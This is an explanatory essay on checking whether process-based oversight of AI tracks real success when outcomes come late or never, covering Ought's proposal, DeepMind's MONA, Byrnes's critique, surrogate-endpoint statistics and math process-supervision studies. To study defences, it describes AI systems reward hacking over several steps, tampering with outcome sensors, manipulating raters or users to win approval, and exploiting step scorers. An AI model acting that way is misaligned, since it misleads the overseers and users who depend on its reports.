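# Validating process-based oversight when outcomes arrive late or never

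## What is process-based oversight, and why does it need checking?

Process-based oversight judges and rewards work by how sound its steps look before the results are known, while outcome-based oversight judges it by the results. The distinction also applies to people. A hospital can review how a surgeon plans an operation, or it can count how many of the surgeon's patients survive. In AI the choice matters because training makes a system produce more of whatever its overseers reward.

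Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its behaviour scores better. This score is called the reward. A reward model is a second model that learns to predict the scores people would give, so that nobody has to read every output.

Suppose a firm hires an adviser on trades, product launches and hiring. Under outcome-based oversight, the owner ties the adviser's pay to the firm's profits. Under process-based oversight, the owner reads each recommendation as it comes in, asks how it is supposed to work, and pays for the ones that seem sound. The owner wants profits, but they arrive late, and a recession or a lucky contract can affect them more than the advice does. The owner can read the recommendations right away, but can't tell from reading them whether recommendations of that kind make money.

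The AI adviser comes from Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), in which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising process. Ought was a research organisation then building an AI research assistant. Developers train the outcome-based version of the adviser on business returns, so it learns actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to help evaluate them. They also describe a mixed version that copies actions people chose in advance but uses a black-box forecast of long-term results to pick among options that look equally good.

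Their question-answering example is closer to what AI developers do every day. An outcome-based developer trains one network to answer questions and rewards good answers. A process-based developer trains one network to write search queries, another to extract the relevant passages from the results, and a third to condense those passages. People demonstrate or rate each step separately.

According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for reasoning tasks relies on outcome rewards alone. This training raises the share of correct final answers but gives no guidance about the reasoning, and a model can reach a correct answer through memorised patterns or spurious correlations.

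### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer process-based oversight. The first is that many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. They list forecasts over years and decades (the long-term consequences of vaccines, for instance), policy, institutional planning, and research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They describe gathering outcome data for these tasks as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Outcome data is plentiful for other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. If developers can only train on outcomes, AI will get good at these other tasks long before it gets good at the ones on the list. Process supervision could close that gap if someone can break a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own and that a person can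 demonstrate or judge.

The second reason is that outcome measures can be gamed. Any outcome measure that developers can write down is a proxy that will not fully separate what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable system under pressure to raise the measure may find it easier to tamper with the sensors, or to corrupt the institution that does the measuring, than to do the work. If training does not use an outcome measure, the system has no such measure to tamper with.

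They admit that history counts against their approach. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured, understandable systems, and end-to-end training on results outperformed them. One reader of the post thought it easier to predict the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. Scarce human attention, on this view, might be better used to specify the outcome. Another reader worried that nobody has the right processes ready for the models to follow.

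That last worry applies to the examples Stuhlmüller and Byun use to show that people already trust process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason from the magnetic record in the surrounding sediment. Nobody had watched either task succeed many times before. But engineers understand their modules largely because they have tested them, and geologists have checked the magnetic record by other means. Trust in both cases therefore still rests on outcomes, though earlier and smaller ones. It is much less clear what earlier outcomes could support trust in a thirty-year policy or a plan for aligning AI systems that do not exist yet.

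### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the most precise version of the idea, a Google DeepMind training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, none of which increases the reward on its own.

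Take the AI adviser again. In spring it recommends that the firm book its revenue earlier, and in autumn it reports record profits. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes some of the autumn reward back to the spring recommendation, so training strengthens the whole manoeuvre, whether or not anybody noticed that the accounting change had made the profit figure meaningless. MONA cuts that link. Its training loop goes like this:

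1. The system takes one step, such as a single recommendation or a single turn of a dialogue.
2. An overseer rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what comes of it. This rating is the approval.
3. The training procedure adds the approval to whatever reward the step earns immediately.
4. It adjusts the system to make steps with a high total more likely, and carries no credit back from later steps to earlier ones.

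Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximises the expected value of rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …, where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. MONA maximises only rᴵ + rᴬ, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, for the current step. All the foresight comes from the overseer, so the system learns long plans only to the extent that the overseer can see the point of each step. Under MONA, the reward for the spring recommendation depends on what the overseer thought of it in spring, and an overseer who saw no business reason for it would rate it low even without suspecting a trick.

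Scoring each step is therefore not enough to get this protection. Much of what machine-learning researchers call process supervision rewards each step, and ordinary training then adds up these rewards over the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this favours behaviour that looks good at each step and also collects a high reward at the end, including hacks. In their three test environments, such training produced multi-step hacks and MONA did not.

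Training with MONA reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo baffled expert players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. For that reason, the MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could mostly still detect and patch.

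The overseer can arrive at an approval in several ways, which Farquhar and colleagues rank roughly by safety. The safest is to ask whether the step would help if the overseer personally had to finish the job. Slightly looser, and often the right choice in their view, is to predict how useful the step will be in the system's own hands. An overseer can also pass the forecasting to a prediction market or a research team, or run the plan in a simulator. At the far end the overseer plays the task out in the real world and uses the result, and MONA has turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning. So the safety comes from keeping results out of the approval, and keeping results out also removes the usual means of finding out that the approvals are wrong. (Somebody could still record the approvals and compare them with results later, as long as the comparison stayed out of the reward. That is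 a separate piece of work, and MONA does not include it.)

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions, if each approval equals the total reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect from the situation the step leads to. This follows because an optimal policy maximises immediate reward plus that future total at every step. A second theorem requires only that each approval equal the total that some fallible expert would go on to collect. The trained system then does at least as well as the expert, so a mediocre performer can still train a better system. But both theorems assume that the approvals are accurate forecasts, of an optimal policy's future reward in the first and of the expert's own in the second. Whether real overseers forecast that well is an empirical question.

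### Byrnes's objection

A system rewarded for approval has a reason to seek approval. Karnofsky (2022) acknowledged this in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, where he described developers asking for a plan that looks good to humans and rewarding it on that basis, "not how well it actually ends up working". He considered this an advantage because the system could get unearned reward only by influencing one fairly simple event, a person reading and approving a plan, whereas a system trained on outcomes could manipulate anything in its environment that affects the measure of outcomes.

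Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, examined Karnofsky's version of the idea, and later added a note that people now also call it MONA. He imagines an AI system developing cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The system thinks in isolation, perhaps for hours, then prints a proposed step, such as listing the technical approaches and the cost of their parts. Supervisors occasionally pause the run, evaluate the printed step without carrying it out, and use their verdict to adjust only the thinking that led to it. Byrnes objects that each printed step is itself the outcome of hidden thinking, even though the series of steps looks like a process from outside. He argues that training shapes this thinking only towards producing steps that the supervisors will rate highly.

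He grants that such training will yield steps that look better to people than they are. He also grants that the accompanying explanations will probably grow more elaborate and then turn into subtle manipulation, or into outright disinformation where the auditors have no way to check. Farquhar and colleagues concede much the same about MONA, which leaves the system with an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

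According to Byrnes, Karnofsky's reply is that producing steps that look better than they are is not the kind of tendency that leads to humans losing control of AI. Byrnes tentatively accepts this. The reply seems fair as an answer about catastrophe, since a system that oversells its next step is very different from one that seizes resources. But it does not help the firm's owner, who wants to know whether the advice is good.

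Byrnes is much more pessimistic on that point. Suppose the system is designing an airplane and proposes an email asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but to reward it properly, the auditor has to identify it as the proposal that moves the project forward among a thousand or a million similar-looking ones, not just confirm that it is reasonable. An auditor who has not followed the project cannot do that without redoing a good part of it. Requests for information are even harder to judge. If the system proposes to spend $225 on a laser safety standard to clear up its uncertainty, the auditor cannot see whether it was uncertain. Byrnes doubts that a system trained like this could accomplish anything significant. He warns that his view assumes future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, that it may not apply to language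 models, and that his complaints may have good answers he did not find.

### What the proposals take for granted

Ought's argument and MONA both depend on approved steps succeeding more often than the alternatives, though not every time. Both are meant for settings where nobody routinely learns whether a step succeeded. If overseers prefer confident plans to sound ones, training will produce confident plans, and without results, nothing in the training will show whether those plans are sound.

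How much results can reveal about the quality of the reasoning depends on how strongly the steps affect the outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem about a model that learns to check reasoning while being rewarded only for correctly predicting the final outcome. If the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, the model's own thinking must pick up information about the steps, but it need not if the connection is weak. The connection is strong in mathematics, where one false line usually ruins a proof. It is weak for a product launch, so a business owner can learn little about an adviser's reasoning from one good year, and a high score for that reasoning is also a weaker predictor of the coming year's results.

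Outcomes can also be missing in different ways, and each makes a different kind of check possible.

Some outcomes arrive late. People will eventually learn what effects a vaccine has after thirty years, and whether a forecast made today was right. But they need to know now whether to trust the forecaster. The outcome will still be a valid check on the AI system that made the forecast, but by then developers will have replaced that system many times.

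Other outcomes are rare. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that developers train to make money using a computer, and that comes up with the idea of sending ransomware. Suppose a deployed agent did something like that once in many thousands of jobs. Results would come back the same day, but nearly all of them would be fine whether oversight was careful or careless, so very few would help distinguish good oversight from bad.

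Some outcomes never arrive. When a government rejects a policy or no one funds a research proposal, nobody observes what the plan would have done. An overseer's rating of that plan can then be compared only with somebody else's judgement.

A single task can have all three problems. A proposed method for keeping advanced AI under control may be meant for systems that are years away, and may guard against a failure that would be rare even without it. If the developers choose a different method, they will never learn how well this one would have worked.

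## What would show that a process score tracks success?

The owner of the firm with the AI adviser might keep a process score for every recommendation, a number that somebody assigns before the results are in. A few years later the owner compares scores with results and finds that high-scored recommendations made money more often than low-scored ones. It is tempting to conclude that the developers should now train the adviser to score higher. That doesn't follow, because "the score tracks success" can mean three different things:

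- The within-system claim: among the pieces of work that one system produces, those with higher scores succeed more often.
- The across-systems claim: of two systems, the one with the higher scores succeeds more often.
- The intervention claim: changing a system in a way that raises its scores also raises its rate of success.

An owner deciding which of today's recommendations to double-check needs only the within-system claim. A buyer choosing between two finished products needs the across-systems claim. Only the intervention claim justifies using the score as a reward, because training on a score is an attempt to change the system.

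### A score that predicts success while training on it does harm

In this invented example, System A attempts 1,000 tasks. Its developers then train it on the process score to produce System B, which attempts 1,000 tasks of the same kind.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scored high | 500 | 900 |
| Successes among them | 400 (80%) | 495 (55%) |
| Tasks scored low | 500 | 100 |
| Successes among them | 200 (40%) | 30 (30%) |
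| All successes | 600 (60%) | 525 (52.5%) |

The score predicts success within System A and within System B. Across all 2,000 tasks combined, 64% of the high-scored work succeeded, compared with 38% of the low-scored work. Yet the training raised the share of high scores from 50% to 90% and lowered the success rate by 7.5 points.

Calibrating the score on System A would not have revealed the problem. Calibration uses cases with known outcomes to estimate the success rate at each score level, which here is 80% for a high score and 40% for a low one. For System B, these rates give a forecast of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. That is 23.5 points too high, and it predicts a rise in success from System A to System B when success actually fell.

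If the training had only made 400 of A's low-scored tasks look better, 40% of those would still have succeeded. High-scored work would then have succeeded 560 times out of 900, or 62%, and the overall rate would have stayed at 60%. Cosmetic improvement therefore explains most of the fall from 80% in the success rate of high-scored work, but none of the fall in total successes. System B succeeds on 75 fewer tasks than A, so the training also damaged the work.

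*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* has a useful name for what the developers lose here.

The 2025 paper defines "surrogate regret" as the expected loss in the real outcome from choosing by the surrogate instead of by the outcome. Developers who choose between A and B by process score pick B, and their surrogate regret is 7.5 points.

### Prentice's criteria

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that stand in for how patients fare. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. This is stricter than what some researchers had asked for, which was only that the surrogate correlate well enough with the outcome.

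Write T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate, Z for the treatment and f for a probability distribution. In the notation that later statisticians adopted, Prentice's definition is:

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, the treatment makes no difference to the surrogate exactly when it makes no difference to the outcome. Checking this directly would take a large number of experiments, so Prentice proposed a condition that researchers can examine in a single dataset:

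f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Once we know the value of a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received must not change our forecast of the outcome, so the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. A second condition, f(T | S) ≠ f(T), requires the surrogate S to carry some information about the outcome T. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) adds the last two of the usual four conditions, that the treatment must affect the surrogate and that it must affect the outcome.

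Here, S is the process score, T is success, and Z records whether developers have trained the system on the score. The two-system example easily meets the companion condition but fails the main one, because the chance of success given a high score is 80% before training and 55% after it. Establishing only the within-system claim checks the companion condition, which is the easier one to meet, and leaves the main condition untested.

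The main condition is hard to meet. Prentice examined a proposal to compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be wide enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. A coarse process score has the same problem. If "high" covers both excellent and barely adequate work, training can change the mix of work within that category, and a high score then no longer indicates the same chance of success.

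Prentice also tied a surrogate's validity to the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He thought evidence for a surrogate might sometimes extend to closely related treatments, but he called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogates. In AI development, every new training method is in effect a new treatment, so his pessimism seems to apply there too.

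The main condition is also hard to test statistically, because it requires that there be no difference. As Buyse and Molenberghs note, an ordinary significance test cannot establish that. The test may find no difference simply because it had too few cases.

Meeting all four conditions guarantees that a surrogate satisfies Prentice's definition when it has two levels, but not always when it has more. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with an artificial dataset in which the surrogate has three levels. The outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of cases at the low, middle and high levels, with or without treatment. The treatment moves cases from the middle level to both extremes, raising the share at the high level from 30% to 50% and the share at the low level from 10% to 30%. The outcome occurs in 56% of cases either way. In a case like this, a developer who reported only the share of work that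 earned the top process score would report a large gain even though outcomes had not improved.

### How the surrogate paradox arises

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, used the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal criteria then in use. Knowing the direction of both links is therefore not enough to determine the direction of the overall effect. According to the short history in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome is not enough either.

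The paradox can arise when training affects outcomes in a way the proxy doesn't capture. Suppose the adviser has a fixed amount of computing time for each recommendation, and the overseer scores the written justification. Training on the score shifts time from checking the figures to writing the justification. Writing a better justification may help a little, because it forces the adviser to think the plan through. But the unchecked figures do more harm than the extra thought does good, and the score doesn't measure whether the figures were checked.

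The score and the outcome may instead share a cause. On easy tasks the adviser reasons cleanly and tends to succeed, while on hard tasks its reasoning is messy and it tends to fail. The score then predicts success because both reflect how easy the task was. Teaching the adviser to write clean-looking reasoning about hard tasks does not make those tasks easier. If the shared cause is the only link between score and success, raising the score this way leaves the success rate unchanged, as in the cosmetic version of System B, which stayed at 60%. If writing the cleaner text also makes the adviser worse at the task, the success rate falls below where it started.

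The paradox can also arise when training raises scores on the wrong cases. Suppose a full written analysis turns failure into success on 600 out of 1,000 tasks, and success into failure on the other 400, which are urgent orders that the analysis delays. The analysis helps on average. But if training makes the adviser write full analyses for the 400 urgent orders and changes nothing else, scores go up and 400 successes become failures. This happens even though training affects outcomes only through the analysis and no hidden third factor is involved, because the average benefit comes from tasks that the training didn't affect.

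*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox. Researchers can test these conditions on observed data, which they could not do with the earlier proposals. Even with these conditions, a developer still needs data in which the relevant change took place.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

Prentice's condition is either met or not met for a single comparison. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) replaced it with two measures of degree in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*.

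Individual-level association concerns patients. It is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome after adjusting for which trial the patient was in and which treatment the patient received. If σ_ST is the remaining covariance between the two, and σ_SS and σ_TT are their remaining variances, then:

R²(individual) = σ_ST² / (σ_SS σ_TT)

Trial-level association concerns treatment effects. Each randomised trial yields a pair of numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (a) and its effect on the outcome (b). The question is how well a predicts b from one trial to the next. In the simplest version, where d_ab is the covariance of the two effects across trials and d_aa and d_bb are their variances:

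R²(trial) = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb)

A value near 1 means that a new treatment's effect on the surrogate closely predicts its effect on the outcome, provided that the new trial resembles the old ones. For a process score, each "trial" would compare a system that received a change, such as a training run, with a version that did not.

A surrogate can predict how individual patients fare even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate barely predicts its effect on the final outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the hazard of a later relapse or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44), but the trial-level R², which measures how well treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome, was only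 0.03. One explanation the paper gives is that doctors act on the surrogate. If patients with a poor early response get more aggressive treatment afterwards, a therapy with worse early responses can end up with equally good survival. A firm that sends every low-scored plan back for rework would weaken the link between its scores and its results in the same way.

Trial-level association is the medical counterpart of the intervention claim, but is easy to mistake for the across-systems claim. In a randomised trial, the two groups differ only by chance and by treatment, so the treatment accounts for any systematic difference in outcome. But two AI systems from different companies differ in almost everything. The stronger one may both reason more presentably and succeed more often, but this is weak evidence of what happens when developers push either system towards more presentable reasoning.

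The intervention claim can also hold when the within-system claim fails. Suppose an adviser reasons most carefully about its hardest tasks. Its high-scored work might then succeed less often than its low-scored work because the tasks are harder. A change that made the adviser as careful on every task as it is on the hardest ones could still raise both its scores and its success. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves the general point for software products. Prentice's condition can hold within every change even though the effect on the score gives no information about the sign of the effect on the outcome. The effects on score and outcome can also match perfectly across changes even though Prentice's condition fails within each one.

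### The data each claim needs

Checking the within-system claim requires cases from a single system with known outcomes, scored by someone who did not know those outcomes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such data in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* for AI agents that write regression tests, small programs that reveal whether a particular bug is present. Each agent worked on code with an unfixed bug. A judge model read the full record of the agent's work and rated it on five aspects, such as how well the agent had reproduced the bug. A test counted as a success if it failed on the buggy code, passed once the real fix was in place, gave the same result on a repeat run, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Neither the agent nor the judge saw the fix.

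Of 1,255 attempts, 208 succeeded. The largest of five judges reached an AUC of 0.728, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 73% of the time (chance would give 50%). The four smaller judges reached between 0.642 and 0.700. The scores therefore carried information about success, but developers already know without a judge whether a test runs, whether it fails on the buggy code, and what it cost to produce. Added to those facts, the largest judge's score raised the AUC by 0.050, and none of the smaller judges added an amount distinguishable from zero. Eight simple counts, including how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests, provided most of the largest judge's gain. Yan and colleagues also repeated the analysis across three sizes of agent, because differences between agents can make scores appear to track success even if they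 don't within each agent.

The sample size for the across-systems claim is the number of systems, so ten thousand scored cases from two systems still give only one comparison. The choice of systems matters too. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a 2025 paper on using language models to evaluate search engines, points out that adding systems of widely varying quality can inflate the correlation between a judge's ranking and the human one, even if the judge cannot tell the best systems apart. Developers usually have to choose among the best systems.

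*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five model judges with human votes on nine systems, which form 36 pairs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.889, or about two pairs in the wrong order, to 0.167, or about fifteen. Every judge's result was compatible with random errors, but nine systems are too few to tell whether the errors were in fact random. This matters because random errors shrink as cases accumulate, while a systematic preference for one style does not. The study used human votes on answers as its reference standard, so it does not show how any of these rankings relate to real-world success.

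Testing whether raising a process score improves outcomes requires an experiment that raises the score. In the simplest design, developers train one copy of a system to raise its process score and give a second copy comparable training without the score. They then set both copies the same tasks, and obtain and compare the outcomes. The result applies to roughly the amount of training pressure they used, because a score that improves work under light pressure can fail under heavy pressure (overoptimisation).

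Experiments with reward models show why accuracy on existing cases can't replace this design. *R-Align* (2026) trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each with a different reward model. The two reward models had comparable accuracy on three standard benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One copy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other's average score collapsed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that did better on a popular benchmark tended to produce smaller gains in training. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted those gains much better. These reward models judged whole answers, not steps, but the same gap between scoring existing work well and improving new work applies to process scores.

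A single intervention can refute a general claim, as the change from A to B does, but it cannot establish one, because it gives only one effect on the score and one on the outcome, and so cannot show how much the relation between them varies. Buyse and colleagues made the same point about single medical trials. Schultzberg therefore asks product teams for a log of past changes, each with its measured effect on the score and its effect on users in a randomised test. Noise in both measurements makes a good relation look weaker than it is. In his main example, a true squared correlation of 0.6 between the effects appears as 0.24, and he corrects it by subtracting the known measurement error.

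Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change, one with low average effects on both score and outcome and the other with high average effects on both. The effects are uncorrelated within each class, but the squared correlation is 0.81 when the classes are pooled. If a team pools prompt revisions with model replacements, the correlation it uses to decide on prompt revisions could come entirely from the difference between the two kinds of change.

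The judge's accuracy may also differ between the original system and the changed one. Suppose a support agent's share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones for both versions, its scores would show a gain of 1.7 percentage points. If it correctly classifies only 87% of the new version's good replies because their style is different, its scores would show a loss of 0.25 points. Scoring more replies would reduce random error but not this bias. A judge biased towards the new style would overstate the gain, and training on its scores would push the system further towards that style.

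Schultzberg tried his method on 183 randomised headline tests from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected squared correlation between the effects on clarity and the effects on clicks was only 0.023. A cautious rule fitted to these data would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale before adopting a headline without a test. The weak relation is not very surprising, since clarity and clicks are different things, and the result might have been better with the right target. But checking whether the model rated clarity correctly would not have shown how weak the relation was.

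Teams that want to reuse an old calibration on a changed system can test it first. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a calibration on one system, then collect a small sample of reference labels from each new system and check whether the average gap between label and forecast is zero. On 4,961 prompts, the calibration passed for three variants of the original system and failed for one deliberately made unhelpful, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the forecast. The labels came from a stronger model, GPT-5, so the test measured agreement with that model, not with what users later experienced. The same check on System B with real outcomes would find a gap of −0.235, but it requires outcomes from B, which A's records don't contain.

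## Where answers are known, does better reasoning go with better results?

Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision thoroughly in mathematics, where an answer key gives the outcome immediately and a person can check each step. In forecasting tournaments, outcomes take weeks or months, but thousands of people have recorded their reasons before the outcomes were known. Reasoning is far easier to compare with results in both fields than in a thirty-year policy, so a weak link between the two here would be a bad sign for harder cases.

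### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. For the outcome-based version, they had the model write many solutions to each training problem, then trained it further on those that ended in the right number. For the process-based version, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and gave the most common answer. Human raters looked for wrong steps in the solutions to 200 problems that each version had answered correctly.

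The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% for the outcome-based one and 22.3% for the process-based one, but their reasoning differed much more. Of the outcome-based version's correct answers, 19.8% had at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the process-based version. Raters often disagreed about what was wrong. The figures fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters must find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one is enough. One faulty solution was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and reached the correct answer of 12.

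Combining the two error rates implies that about 61% of the outcome-based version's solutions had a right answer and no wrong step, against 69% for the process-based version. So a change in training that clearly improved the reasoning barely changed how often the final answer was right. Outcome-based training was the better choice for someone who needs only the answer, since its labels are a few characters per problem and a worked solution takes a person much longer to write. A pupil trying to learn the method would be worse off with the outcome-based version.

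Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to choose among the 96 solutions. They trained one only on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

| How the model learned | How it chose its answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
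| From human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Using either reward model to choose among solutions improved both answers and reasoning, and the human step labels added surprisingly little. On individual steps, the outcome-trained reward model agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, but it agreed with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise bad steps, perhaps because that is easier for a model than working out the answer.

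This may be true only of mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues point out that bad conduct can improve results in other domains. An assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and training on those ratings would then favour the manipulation.

Six months later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder set of problems, using about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes how they generated many solutions to each problem, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and counted how many of the selected solutions reached the correct answer. With the process-supervised reward model, the selected solutions were correct for 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. *AI capabilities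 can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the model's advantage over outcome supervision at about 8%.

That advantage grew as the number of solutions per problem increased. Having more solutions also makes it more likely that a wrong one will score well, so the step-trained scores seem to have stayed more reliable as the number grew. But Lightman and colleagues chose among finished solutions, which tests the within-system claim and not the intervention claim. OpenAI said at the time that nobody knew how broadly the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

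### How step scoring has changed

Human step labels are expensive, and researchers soon found ways to compute them. In one common method, a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *PRO-Step* (2026), which extends process scoring to systems that look up documents as they reason, lists such methods among those that let researchers train process reward models on a larger scale. These methods have also spread to AI agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Other recent work trains step checkers with formal verification tools, programs that check logical steps mechanically.

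A score from such repeated attempts is a forecast of the outcome, whether or not the step looks sound to a person, so its link with results is built in. But developers can only compute it where they have an answer key or another quick way to tell success from failure, and process-based oversight is most attractive where they have neither.

Even in mathematics, learned step scores have proved less reliable than early results suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) describes findings that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *BioPRM* (2026), which scores the steps of biological laboratory protocols, still cites two benchmarks of this kind as reasons to compare learned step checkers with such critics. *VeriGate* (2026)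 warns that a model in training may exploit a step scorer's quirks. Researchers have also built process reward models for science and medicine, but according to *PRO-Step* most of the research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct.

### How much outcomes reveal about individual steps

If enough outcomes were available, could developers do without step labels altogether? Two theoretical papers give what look like opposite answers.

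Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner who sees only the totals can then look for the set of step rewards that best fits them, and use these estimates as if somebody had labelled the steps. The error in predicting how well a new policy will do is, up to a constant factor, at most

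H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the recorded policy took it. Solving for n, the number of attempts needed grows with H³, so a task ten times as long may need a thousand times as many attempts. That is a lot, but it is not exponential growth.

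The result is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel. An estimate that is 0.2 too high for an early step and 0.2 too low for a late one still gives the right total. The proof relies on different paths passing through the same intermediate situation. If the early errors differed from path to path, no single later error could cancel them all, and the learner would detect that some of the totals were wrong.

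This protection depends on different paths leading to the same situation. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps. If those steps form a single path that never meets another, the new policy takes the whole path 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often, and C is at least that large. Jia and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when each word fragment in a language model's text is treated as a step. The situation is then the entire text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same situation. Their theorem still holds, but it may no longer be useful.

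Jia and colleagues also warn anyone who scores steps by repeated attempts. They prove that scores based on changes in the chance of success always preserve the best policy, while scores based on the chances themselves can fail to. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of success. Step A raises this to 80%, where it stays whatever the model does next. Step B lowers it to 40%, because the model usually follows B with a mistake, but the best next step after B would raise it to 90%. Adding up the chances after each step gives 1.6 for A and at most 1.3 for B, so training would favour A. Adding up the changes gives +30 points for A and +40 for B followed by its best next step, which correctly ranks B higher.

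Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, found an exponential barrier. He models a process that ends in a simple pass or fail, such as a chip going through a factory or a language model working through a long argument. Each later stage blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, because some good work gets spoiled and some bad work gets repaired. If only a fraction η of the statistical difference survives each stage, then telling whether a step was good, from outcomes alone, takes at least

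n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^d × Δ²)

outcomes, where d is the number of stages still to come, Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions are immediately after the step, and ε is the total error that the test may make. Turned around, n outcomes can reveal the quality of steps up to about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) stages before the end. Emadi calls this the critical horizon.

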